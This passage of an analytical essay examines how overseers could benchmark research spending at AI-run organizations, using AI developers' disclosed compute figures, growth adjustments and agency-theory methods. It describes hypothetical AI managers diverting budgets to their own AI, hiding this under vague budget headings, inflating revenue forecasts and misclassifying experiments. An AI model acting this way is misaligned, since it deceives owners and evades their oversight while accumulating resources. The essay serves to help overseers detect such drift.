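The percentages in the table cover chips used to answer customers' questions as well as chips used to train and test new models, so they are not research intensities. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that research took most of the first-half compute expense and that serving customers is estimated to have taken less than a third. A third of that expense is $2.98 billion, so if everything else was research, Anthropic spent at least $5.96 billion on research compute, or 37% of its revenue.

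The company's profit margin allows a closer estimate. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts it at 85%. If this is the gross margin for the half-year (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers), serving customers would have cost 15% of revenue, or $2.4 billion. That is 27% of the compute bill, consistent with Downing's "less than a third". The remaining $6.5 billion would put research compute at 40% of revenue.

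This estimate could be too low or too high. If the direct costs of serving customers include things other than compute, such as customer support, then more than $6.5 billion of compute went to research. But some compute may have gone to neither research nor customers, for example to the company's own office systems, which would make the research figure lower.

Including staff costs probably raises the ratio above 50%. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year, so its operating expenses were $17.0 billion, including $8.0 billion for things other than compute. That $8.0 billion, or 49% of revenue, paid for researchers as well as salespeople, lawyers and advertising. Anthropic's research intensity was about 52% if a quarter of it went to research staff, and about 65% if half did.

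The answer also depends on how an analyst treats pay in shares. Tully reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the same half-year, excluding equity pay and some other noncash charges. The gap between that profit and the reported loss is $2.3 billion, or 14% of revenue, so two analysts could calculate research intensities several points apart from the same accounts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also recorded $2 billion in noncash charges that quarter for matching its employees' charitable donations. That was 12% of revenue and was not research spending, even where the donors were researchers.

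Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, used press reports to estimate revenue and costs for 2025. It put revenue at $4.5 billion, model training at $4.1 billion, compute for serving customers at $2.7 billion, and staff and everything else at $2.9 billion. Epoch counts the training cost as research compute, which equals 91% of revenue. Adding all staff and other costs would bring the total to 156%, so the true research intensity was somewhere between the two.

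Epoch calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative, but they are broadly consistent with the prospectus. Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on compute in the first half of 2025 and about $3 billion in the fourth quarter. If third-quarter spending was between the first-half quarterly average and the fourth-quarter level, the total for the year was between $6.5 billion and $8.3 billion, a range that includes Epoch's estimate of $6.8 billion.

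### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

The figures for OpenAI are rougher because they come from estimates and testimony. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on serving customers, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis.

OpenAI spent more on research compute in 2024 than it earned in revenue. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $6.5 billion a year later. If that figure grew at a steady rate, the two companies earned about $3.9 billion in 2024. OpenAI earned only part of that, so its research compute cost more than 125% of its revenue.

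OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That implies about $17 billion in 2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion in August 2025 and had passed $40 billion a year later. Its revenue was thus probably around $12 billion in 2025 and will probably be below $50 billion in 2026, so compute spending would exceed revenue in both years. The 2024 split is not a reliable guide to these totals, because OpenAI now serves far more customers.

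MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. According to Epoch's figures from those documents, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half of the year. The table shows all four companies. A dash means there is no separate figure for research.

| Company | Period | Revenue | All compute | Research compute | All compute as a share of revenue | Research compute as a share of revenue |
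|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Under $4 billion | $7 billion | $5 billion | Over 175% | Over 125% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $27 million | $192 million | $183 million | 711% | 678% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $180 million | $142 million | 340% | 268% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | 151% | 91% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $12 billion | About $17 billion | – | About 140% | – |
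| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $6.0–6.5 billion | 55% | 37–40% |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | – | 58% | – |
| OpenAI | 2026 (forecast) | Probably under $50 billion | $50 billion | – | Over 100% | – |

Adding all staff costs would raise MiniMax's research ratio from 268% to 358% and Z.ai's from 678% to 944%. Both companies still had very little revenue. Even now, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

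The companies look much more alike when spending is divided by total costs instead of revenue, as suggested above for start-ups. In 2025, research compute was 42% of total costs at Anthropic, 45% at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai. At Anthropic, research compute was still about 35–38% of total costs in the first half of 2026, although it had fallen by more than half as a share of revenue. Nearly all of the difference between 91% and 678% comes from differences in the companies' revenue.

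### AI laboratories inside larger companies

Google and Meta also develop leading AI models, but their accounts are of little use here. Epoch AI points out that Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies with huge numbers of chips, only some of which go to the labs. The parent companies' research budgets also cover other products, and their revenue comes largely from advertising.

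If a parent company moved money from other research to its AI laboratory, the parent's research intensity would not change, as with the drug firm described earlier.

The comparison is harder still because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google and Meta own theirs and spread the purchase price over several years.

### Why the ratio can fall while research spending grows

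Anthropic's spending on research compute roughly tripled, from $4.1 billion in 2025 to a rate of about $13 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Revenue rose sevenfold over the same period, from $4.6 billion to a rate of $33 billion a year, so research compute fell from about 90% of revenue to about 40%. Nvidia's ratio of R&D to revenue also fell because its revenue grew faster than its R&D spending.

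Building a model costs the same whether ten thousand or ten million people use it. The cost of serving customers grows with use, but at Anthropic it grew more slowly than revenue, so its share of revenue fell from 60% in 2025, on Epoch's figures, to about 15% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's total compute spending as a share of revenue fell by 96 percentage points, of which about 45 came from serving and 51 from research.

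Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. They compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which must pay for the planes whether or not it fills the seats. At that lead time, Anthropic would have ordered much of its compute for early 2026 by the middle of 2025. It earned less in the first half of 2025 than in an average week of the third quarter of 2026. The 55% ratio therefore reflects an old revenue forecast as much as a decision about how much research to do.

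AI that speeds up research also gives a developer a reason to buy more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labor, by people or AI, and C is research compute. Researchers come up with ideas, and compute tests them. If AI doubles L, an extra unit of compute produces 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as much progress as before, because there are more ideas waiting for a test. If progress is worth as much as before and compute costs the same, the company should keep buying until C has doubled too.

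METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half after allowing for the extra compute. The exact figure depends on how one models the acceleration, but a developer whose AI is getting better at research plausibly has an incentive to add research compute, so that compute should grow quickly with or without drift.

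Anthropic's ratio of compute costs to revenue had been falling, but it rose from 48% in the second quarter of 2026 to 58% in the third, when compute costs grew by 77% and revenue by 47%. The main cause seems to have been the price of chips. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which costs considerably more than capacity under its long contracts. If it cost 50% more, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion at long-term prices, and the ratio would have stayed at 48%. Anthropic also lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts, according to Nolan. Without those, the ratio would have been 56%.

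The ratio may not fall much further. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You traces that spending from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and estimates that OpenAI's is tripling each year. Revenue growth of 47% a quarter compounds to 4.7 times a year, only slightly faster than the growth in Anthropic's compute spending. If revenue growth slows again and spending keeps growing at the same rate, the ratio will start to rise.

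Much of Anthropic's spending for next year is already fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's total commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. If that were all of the year's compute expense, Anthropic would need revenue of $122 billion to keep compute at 58% of revenue. If revenue stayed at its October rate of $81 billion a year, compute would be 87% of revenue. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70%, by value, of the main compute deals in the original prospectus, so weak sales would raise the ratio whatever managers did.

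### What the accounts leave out

Outsiders have to trust the company's division of compute between research and customers. Forlini describes Anthropic software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at several cloud providers. With such software, the same chip could serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night, and only internal records would show the split. The company must also decide whether to count the cost of idle chips as research or as serving customers. If a tenth of Anthropic's first-half compute had been standing by for peaks in customer demand, charging it to research instead of serving would have raised research intensity by 5.5 percentage points.

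AI developers' accounts probably understate how much AI contributes to their research, because developers get their own models at cost. At a gross margin of 85%, work that a customer would pay $100 million for costs the developer about $15 million. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. As agents take over work from salaried researchers, the same amount of research may be recorded as a smaller expense.

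Leasing will make comparisons over time harder. Anthropic used to buy mostly computing services, and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat these leases more like investments. Suppose a developer with revenue of $10 billion pays $2.5 billion a year for a computing service. Its compute ratio is 25%. If it leases the same chips for the same annual payment, it might record $2 billion of depreciation as compute expense and $500 million of interest on a separate line. The ratio would then fall to 20%.

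Revenue disclosures also have gaps. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it compute and have invested in it. Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each company or how much it pays each one. How a developer records marketplace sales changes its research intensity, because revenue is the denominator. If a marketplace sells $100 of AI services and keeps $20, one developer might record revenue of $100 and a $20 selling cost, while another records revenue of $80. If each spent $40 on research, the first would have a research intensity of 40% and the second 50%.

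Strauss and O'Reilly also want Anthropic to report how many tokens it processes for customers, what it earns and spends per token, and how much of its contracted capacity is in use. (Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI companies use to measure and bill most usage.) They note that American oil and gas producers already have to report their output, average prices and production costs under common definitions. Cost per token would help explain why the cost of serving customers fell from 60% of Anthropic's revenue to about 15%. The company may have made its models cheaper to run, or found customers who pay more for the same computing.

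None of these figures would show an overseer what the research was for. A developer can use research compute to train its next product, run safety tests, or run experiments that never lead to a product. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and according to Longterm Wiki, most of that compute probably went to experiments and models that it did not release.

Anthropic has proposed closing part of this gap. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things to publish and gives a first snapshot of each: how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Measuring the allocation in compute instead of dollars would avoid the distortions from chip prices and leases. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data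 so they can check the numbers.

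## Which benchmark, if any, fits an organization run by AI?

The best benchmark for most AI-run organizations is the budget their owners approved, provided the owners understood it and it lists work on the organization's own AI separately. It is the closest thing to a written record of what the owners want. The alternatives are the industry whose product the organization sells, AI developers run by people, the organization's own past, and a statistical prediction. All four rely on what is usual, and AI may change that faster than anyone can collect data on it.

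### The industry whose product it sells

An AI-run drug firm still has to test its drugs on patients, satisfy regulators and earn its money back before its patents expire. Profit margins and the supply of promising compounds should therefore affect its research budget much as they affect other drug makers' budgets. Industry figures are also public, and one firm's AI managers can do little to influence them.

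The main weakness is that the industry figure covers all kinds of research, so it can't reveal a shift like the drug firm's from drug research to its own AI. If an overseer can get the firm to split its research budget, it makes more sense to leave out the work on its AI and compare the rest with the industry's 17.8%. This comparison isn't exact, because other drug makers also do some work on their own AI. The firm's drug research was 17% of revenue before the shift and 11% afterward. A gap of six or seven points is within the ordinary spread between companies, so it would justify asking the firm about the change but wouldn't be enough to accuse it of wrongdoing.

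### AI developers run by people

AI developers have the most experience with research that runs mainly on compute and leaves much of the work to AI agents. Their accounts show what this research costs and how quickly spending on it can grow. An AI-run organization that sells AI would also be in the same industry as these developers.

AI developers are a poor benchmark for other organizations because AI is their product. If a drug firm spent 30% of its revenue on its own AI, that spending would look modest next to Anthropic's 40%.

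The developers' ratios also depend heavily on how well they forecast demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrated this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 with a hypothetical company that buys $100 billion of compute a year. Half serves customers and brings in $150 billion of revenue. The other half goes to research, so research compute is 33% of revenue. The company has to order its compute in advance, and whatever customers don't use goes to research.

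If customers needed only $40 billion of compute, revenue at the same rate would be $120 billion, research would get $60 billion, and the ratio would be 50%. If they needed $60 billion, the ratio would be 22%. The ratio can therefore change with customer demand even when the company hasn't decided to do more or less research.

The developers are hard to compare even with one another, partly because they record sales through cloud companies differently. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), when a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic records all of the revenue and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from cloud companies' sales of its models and did not pay for the compute. Since renegotiating with Microsoft in April 2026, it has received none of the revenue from OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts.

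Comparing how developers divide their research avoids this problem. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). An AI-run developer whose safety share fell to 1% would stand out even if its research intensity was normal. But these figures cover one week at one company, and other developers may define safety work differently.

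### Its own past

The best-supported benchmark is an organization's own record of research intensity, which in Coad's data predicts a company's later intensity much better than the industry average does.

However, the record becomes hard to interpret at the point where AI systems took over. Suppose a firm's research intensity was steady at 20% under human managers, fell to 15% in the first year under AI, and then rose to 17% and 19%. The final figure is unremarkable compared with the human years, but it is a rise of four points in two years from the first AI year. Whether the rise matters depends on what the owners expected to happen to the savings, which the record doesn't show. An organization that AI has run from the start has no earlier record.

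### A prediction from margin, growth and size

A statistician could fit an equation to data on many companies and use it to predict what a particular organization would spend. Statisticians call the gap between the actual and predicted ratios the residual. An invented equation of this kind is

predicted ratio = −2 + 0.3m + 0.2g − 2n,

where m is the gross margin in percent, g is revenue growth in percent, and n is 0 for revenue of $1 billion, 1 for $10 billion, and so on. For a drug firm with revenue of $1 billion, a margin of 60% and growth of 10%, the prediction is 18%. If the firm actually spends 20%, its residual is 2 points.

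A prediction takes into account good reasons to spend more than average. The profit-maximizing formula implies that a firm that earns more on each sale should do more research. Margins also limit how much research a firm can pay for out of sales. On another episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that an AI developer can turn $10 of capacity for serving customers into $50 of revenue and spend all of the profit on training. Training would equal 80% of that revenue. If the same $10 brought in only $15, the limit would be 33%.

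The equation's main weakness is that it is least reliable for unusual organizations, where an overseer most needs it. For an AI developer with revenue of $10 billion and a margin of 80% whose revenue has just quadrupled, the equation predicts an R&D intensity of 80%. Growth accounts for 60 of those percentage points, but few companies in any ordinary data set grow that fast. The equation also leaves out differences in firms' research ability, which matter a great deal within industries.

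AI managers can also change the inputs to the prediction. If they cut the cost of manufacturing drugs and the margin rises from 60% to 70%, the predicted ratio rises from 18% to 21%. The firm could then spend another $30 million on its own AI without increasing its residual, even if its owners would have preferred to keep the money.

### The budget its owners approved

Unlike the public figures, an approved budget can separate spending on self-improvement from other research. Suppose the drug firm's board approves $170 million for drug research and $30 million for work on the firm's AI. If the firm instead spends $110 million and $90 million, the total still matches the budget, but $60 million has shifted from drug research to the AI. An agency can use the same method, because comparing spending with a budget doesn't require revenue, competitors or a long history.

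Firms often have good reason to depart from a budget. If a drug fails in March, it makes sense to stop testing it even if the budget funds tests until December. It is therefore more useful to know whether someone with authority agreed to the change before the firm spent the money than whether the firm kept to its budget.

The main weakness is that AI may have written the budget. The AI systems could have proposed $90 million for themselves, perhaps under a heading such as "discovery platform". A board that relied on the same systems for advice might have agreed, in which case spending would match the budget exactly.

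*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues, about a similar problem in AI research, that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. It proposes that independent auditors pick an important piece of work and question the people responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. An auditor could test a budget in the same way by asking the directors what the discovery platform does and why its cost tripled. Keeping the last budget that people drafted themselves would also help, as a fixed baseline for later ones.

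### Adjusting for growth

Companies pay for research before it brings in revenue, so dividing research spending by the same year's revenue makes a fast-growing company's spending look excessive. A company with $1 billion in revenue that spends $1 billion on research has a research intensity of 100%. If its revenue quadruples the next year, the original $1 billion is only 25% of the new revenue.

More generally, if revenue is multiplied by G each year and research takes L years to pay off, the adjusted ratio is the ordinary ratio divided by G^L.

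| Research as a share of current revenue | Change in revenue per year | Wait until research pays off | Research as a share of revenue at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Quadruples | 1 year | 25% |
| 100% | Quadruples | 6 months | 50% |
| 100% | Doubles | 1 year | 50% |
| 20% | Grows by 5% | 10 years | 12% |
| 20% | Shrinks by 10% | 1 year | 22% |

Amodei gave another invented example that shows why this matters for AI developers. A model costs $1 billion to train one year. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. Its training cost is 25% of its revenue. But in that second year the company also spends $10 billion training the next model, so its research intensity is 250%. The next model would have to bring in $40 billion for its training cost to be 25% of its revenue too. An overseer could ask what reason there is to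 expect revenue to grow tenfold.

The adjustment makes a large difference. Anthropic's estimated $4.1 billion of research compute in 2025 was 91% of that year's revenue, but only 12% of the $33.3 billion the company took in during the first nine months of 2026. If research compute grows as fast as You estimates for all compute, dividing last year's spending, rather than this year's, by this year's revenue cuts the ratio to about a quarter of its size at Anthropic and a third at OpenAI.

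An overseer who adjusts the organization's ratio should adjust the benchmark too. In an industry that grows by 5% a year, a one-year adjustment lowers a benchmark of 17.8% only to 17.0%.

Next year's revenue is a forecast, so AI managers who wanted to spend more on themselves could forecast rapid growth. If they spent $1 billion after forecasting $4 billion in revenue and the firm took in only $1.5 billion, the adjusted ratio would be 67% instead of 25%. It is safer to divide last year's research spending by this year's actual revenue. The result arrives a year late, but overseers can record the forecasts and check whether the managers are consistently too optimistic. Even a correct forecast doesn't prove that the research caused the growth.

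### Other denominators

Research spending can also be divided by something other than revenue. The drug firm, for example, has revenue of $1 billion and spends $400 million on making and delivering its drugs, so its gross profit is $600 million. It also spends $200 million on research and $200 million on everything else, for a total operating cost of $800 million. These costs include $300 million of compute: $150 million for production and delivery, $120 million for research and $30 million for the rest.

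The table compares the ratios in the original accounts with the ratios after each of three separate changes. In the first, sales fall by a quarter and the costs of making and delivering the drugs fall in proportion. In the second, the firm starts counting a distributor's $100 million fee as both revenue and a direct cost, after previously leaving it out of both. In the third, the firm replaces $60 million of researchers' pay with $60 million of compute.

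| Situation | Research ÷ revenue | Research ÷ gross profit | Research ÷ total operating cost | Research compute ÷ total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accounts | 20% | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| Sales fall by a quarter | 27% | 44% | 29% | 46% |
| Distributor's fee added to revenue | 18% | 33% | 22% | 40% |
| Compute replaces researchers' pay | 20% | 33% | 25% | 50% |

Dividing research spending by total operating cost gives the steadiest ratio when sales change, but the ratio rises when the firm cuts other costs. If AI saved the firm $200 million on production, research would rise from 25% to 33% of operating cost even though the firm did no more research.

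Gross profit is better than revenue for comparing companies that keep very different shares of what customers pay them, such as a retailer and a software publisher. It also removes the effect of the distributor's fee. But the ratio of R&D to gross profit is meaningless for a company that sells at a loss, and in a slump it exaggerates the change as much as the ratio to revenue does.

Only the compute ratio changes when spending shifts from staff pay to compute. Chan and colleagues propose breaking down an AI company's compute use into several stages of training, evaluation, experiments, AI agents that work inside the company, and services for customers. If the agents' share grows relative to the customers' share, this suggests that AI is taking over research. The comparison helps distinguish that change from ordinary company growth, though two companies might classify the same work differently.

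None of these ratios would show whether the extra compute in the last row went to drugs or to the firm's own AI. Choosing the right numerator matters more than choosing the denominator. If spending on the firm's AI triples from $30 million to $90 million, it rises from 3% to 9% of revenue, from 5% to 15% of gross profit, and from about 4% to 11% of operating cost, so any of the three denominators would reveal the change.

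### The same 20% in four organizations

Four hypothetical AI-run organizations each spend 20% on research: a drug developer with revenue of $1 billion, a retailer with revenue of $10 billion that rents its AI from a supplier, an AI developer with revenue of $10 billion, and an agency that processes disability claims on a budget of $1 billion. The table shows what an overseer using each benchmark would expect. The 18% for drugs is the US industry figure, and the 40% for AI developers is Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026. The other figures are invented, and the predictions use the equation above.

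| Organization | Product's industry | Human-run AI developers | Own past | Prediction | Approved budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug developer | 18% | 40% | 19% | 18% | 20% |
| Retailer | 1% | 40% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| AI developer | 40% | 40% | 55% | 40% | 45% |
| Public agency | – | – | 5% | – | 5% |

For the drug developer, 20% is ordinary by every benchmark except the AI developers' figure, which is irrelevant to it. The firm could still shift spending from drugs to its own AI without changing the total, so the overseer should check the separate lines of the budget.

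Spending 20% of revenue on research is extraordinary for the retailer. If its gross margin is 25%, it has $2.5 billion left after paying for its goods, and spending $2 billion of that on research leaves $500 million for stores, staff and warehouses. The retailer also has little reason to improve an AI system that belongs to its supplier. It might be building a replacement for the rented system, and that could be a good idea, but the owners approved spending only 2%.

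A normal ratio would not be very reassuring here either. If the retailer's AI managers raised the rental contract from $100 million to $500 million a year, the accounts would show a higher operating cost and no extra research, but the supplier could use the money to improve the same AI. For an organization that rents its AI, payments to the supplier are at least as important to watch as the research budget.

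The AI developer's 20% is oddly low. One innocent explanation is that demand exceeded the company's forecast, so it used chips meant for research to serve customers. A less innocent one is that its managers recorded experiments as a cost of serving customers. A test that flags only high ratios would miss this. Adjusting for growth makes the figure look stranger, because the developer's revenue has doubled in a year, and if it doubles again, this year's research spending will equal only 10% of next year's revenue.

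Most of the benchmarks can't be applied to the agency, because it has no margin or revenue growth to put into the equation and there may be no similar agency to compare it with. It spent $200 million on research after the legislature approved $50 million, so the other $150 million must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from funding for the staff who decide claims. If the legislature had approved $200 million for a new claims system, the same 20% would be ordinary.

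### The case that none of them fits

A skeptic could object that all these comparisons assume research spending measures roughly the same thing in an AI-run organization as elsewhere. In a firm run by people, salaries can be sorted roughly by purpose, with a chemist's counted as drug research and an accountant's as administration. Once AI replaces both, a single pool of compute may do the chemistry, keep the accounts and improve the AI itself, and someone has to decide how to divide the bill. Moving $50 million of that bill from administration to research would raise the drug firm's research intensity by five percentage points, even though the work itself stayed the same.

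Chan and colleagues expect compute to make up a growing share of AI companies' research spending as AI takes over researchers' work. They warn that larger training runs, changes in the price of compute, or waste could also raise the share. Payroll is also becoming a poor measure of how much work gets done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although that doesn't necessarily mean they do eight times as much research.

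Cheaper research would cause a more serious problem. Suppose AI halves the cost of the drug firm's research, from $170 million to $85 million. If the firm spends the savings on its own AI, that spending rises from $30 million to $115 million, but research intensity stays at 20%. The firm does as much drug research as before, so even an overseer who checked its output would find nothing wrong. An overseer who knew the new cost of research would expect a ratio of 11.5%, but one relying on the industry's past figures would still expect about 18%. But cheaper research can be a good reason to do more of it, so 11.5% isn't necessarily the right benchmark either.

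Outsiders have little chance of learning the new cost. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year ago. Its research hasn't necessarily become cheaper, since its spending on research compute has also risen sharply. The speed estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

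Human-run developers may also be a poor benchmark. A benchmark should show what an organization would spend if nothing were wrong, but these companies may be spending as much as they do because they are racing one another. Amodei expects that "companies will compete to push their research budgets up". Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. In its proposal for public measurements, Anthropic says it would expect its own numbers to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace. Some proposals for slowing AI development include caps on the compute that developers use to make AI more capable, according to *Comprehension Audits*. Such a cap could lower every developer's ratio at once, so a ratio that looked normal for an AI-run developer one year would look excessive the next.

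These objections are strong against any fixed percentage taken from other organizations but weaker against an approved budget, because owners can decide what to spend on AI without knowing what research costs elsewhere. Owners can also revise the budget when costs fall, as long as they find out about the savings. Racing is harder to deal with, because owners may knowingly approve a very large research budget for fear of falling behind. Spending that budget might be bad for everyone else, even though it would not be drift.

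### Typical spending and desirable spending

Companies' usual research spending may be far from what would be best for society. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1998) conservatively estimate that the best level of research investment is at least two to four times the actual level. A company pays for all of its own research, but its customers, its competitors and later researchers get some of the benefit, so it invests too little. Competition can also push firms to do too much research, for instance when they duplicate one another's work or profit by replacing a rival's product with a slightly better one, but Jones and Williams find that firms do too little on balance.

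The working-paper version, *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1997), shows where a factor of four comes from. Let s be the share of the economy's output that goes to research. In its model, the return that economists estimate for research is

ρ = λg/s,

where g is the yearly growth in productivity and λ is lower the more researchers duplicate one another's work. If s quadruples while λ and g stay the same, the return falls to a quarter of its old value. Estimates of the return average about 28% a year, even when they count only the benefits within the industry that does the research. Society should keep adding research until the return falls to what other investments earn, which the paper puts at no more than 7%, the long-run return on the stock market. Since 28% is four times 7%, research should quadruple.

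The full formula for the ratio of the best share to the actual share is

ρ/[r − (1 − λ)G],

where r is the return on other investments and G is the growth rate of the economy. The term that the simple calculation leaves out can only make the denominator smaller, so four is a cautious figure given these returns. With λ at 0.5 and growth of 3%, for example, the ratio would be 5.1. A later paper by Jones and Summers (a different Jones) also finds that the benefits of innovation to society are many times its cost, even on conservative assumptions.

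A drug firm that spent 36% of its revenue on drug research, twice the industry's ratio, might therefore be doing more good than its competitors, even though it would look suspicious beside them. But multiplying an industry's ratio by two or four would not give a better benchmark, because the estimate is for a whole economy and the return on one more dollar of research may be much higher in some industries than in others. The owners of a single firm would also pay for all the extra research, while much of the benefit went to other people.

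The estimate also does little to justify heavy spending by an AI-run firm on improving itself. If the firm keeps its improvements secret, other companies learn less from them than they would from a published drug patent. The model also includes only what research adds to people's consumption, so it leaves out the risk that people lose control of a more capable AI system.

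## How large a departure from the benchmark would warrant scrutiny?

A gap between an organization's research spending and its benchmark deserves a closer look if it exceeds the organization's ordinary variation, lasts for several periods, brings no matching gain in sales or service, and lacks approval from a person with authority. Nobody knows how many percentage points the gap would have to be. There is no recorded case of an AI-run organization drifting, so nobody can test whether a cutoff separates organizations that drifted from those that didn't. But economists and accountants have long studied abnormal spending at companies run by people, and their results give some idea of how reliable such a test would be.

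### Managers who spend more than owners want

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers benefit when a firm grows beyond the size that is best for its shareholders. They control more resources, their pay tends to rise with sales, and they have more senior posts to offer middle managers. Paying cash to shareholders leaves managers with less, so they may have to persuade investors to fund the next expansion.

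The conflict is worst in a firm with a lot of free cash flow, which Jensen defines as the cash left after the firm has funded every project that earns more than its cost of capital. His main example is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. The industry needed to shrink because oil consumption had fallen, but companies kept spending heavily on exploration. Jensen cites estimates that a dollar spent on exploration and development produced at most 90 cents of value, and possibly less than 60. Oil companies also bought businesses unrelated to oil, including retailers and a maker of office equipment.

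Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration. Industrial companies' share prices tended to rise on news of more investment, and the US securities regulator found a similar response to increases in research. Whether a rise in spending is wasteful can therefore depend on the industry.

*Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* credits Jensen with transforming how economists understand payouts to shareholders. AI managers have no salaries or promotions to gain, but Omohundro argues that they have another reason to want resources. If Jensen's reasoning carries over, organizations with plenty of cash and few good uses for it warrant the closest scrutiny. An example is an AI-run drug maker that gets most of its revenue from one old blockbuster. A young AI company that must raise money from investors every year faces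 more outside scrutiny. Jensen also saw debt as a check on managers, since a firm that owes $150 million a year in interest can't spend that money on itself.

### Predicting what a company should have spent

Jensen's theory says which firms are likely to overspend, but not by how much. In 2006, the accounting researcher Richardson estimated the amount by predicting each company's investment from its circumstances and treating the rest as excess. The method has four steps:

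1. Add up what the company invested during the year, including research, equipment and acquisitions.
2. Subtract the cost of maintaining what it already had, using depreciation and amortization as an estimate. The average company in Richardson's sample invested 13.1% of its assets and needed 5.7% for maintenance, which left 7.4% for new investment.
3. Fit an equation to data on many companies: new investment = a + b × growth prospects + c × cash + d × size + e × last year's new investment + other factors + residual.
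4. Treat a positive residual as over-investment and a negative one as under-investment, then compare it with the company's free cash flow.

If the equation predicts $150 million of new investment for a drug firm with $2 billion of assets, and the firm invests $210 million, its residual is $60 million, or 3% of assets. Richardson found that companies with the most free cash flow did most of the over-investing, as Jensen's theory predicts. Companies with some forms of oversight, such as activist shareholders, over-invested less.

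The method makes the residuals average zero, so some companies will seem to over-invest even if every company spends exactly what its owners want. If all companies overspent by the same share of assets, the excess would become part of the constant, a, and no residual would reveal it. The method would thus fail in the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues, where a whole economy drifts together.

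Including last year's investment also makes the residual understate overspending that persists. Suppose e is 0.5 and a firm that normally invests 8% of its assets raises this to 12% permanently. Its residual is 4 points in the first year. From the second year on, the equation predicts 10%, so the residual is only 2 points, although the firm is overspending as much as before.

In *Discussion of overinvestment of free cash flow*, Bergstresser (2006) agrees that companies' investment responds too strongly to their current cash flow, but sees "conceptual and implementation problems" in Richardson's attempt to identify the cause. Another possible cause, described earlier, is that outside money is expensive. If so, a company's residual would rise when cash arrived and allowed it to start spending the right amount.

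Other accounting researchers have mostly looked for the opposite behavior, in which managers cut spending to improve this year's profit. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, studied "discretionary expenses", meaning research, advertising, and selling and administrative costs. With D for these expenses, S for last year's sales and A for total assets at the start of the year, the equation is

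D/A = a + b(1/A) + c(S/A) + residual.

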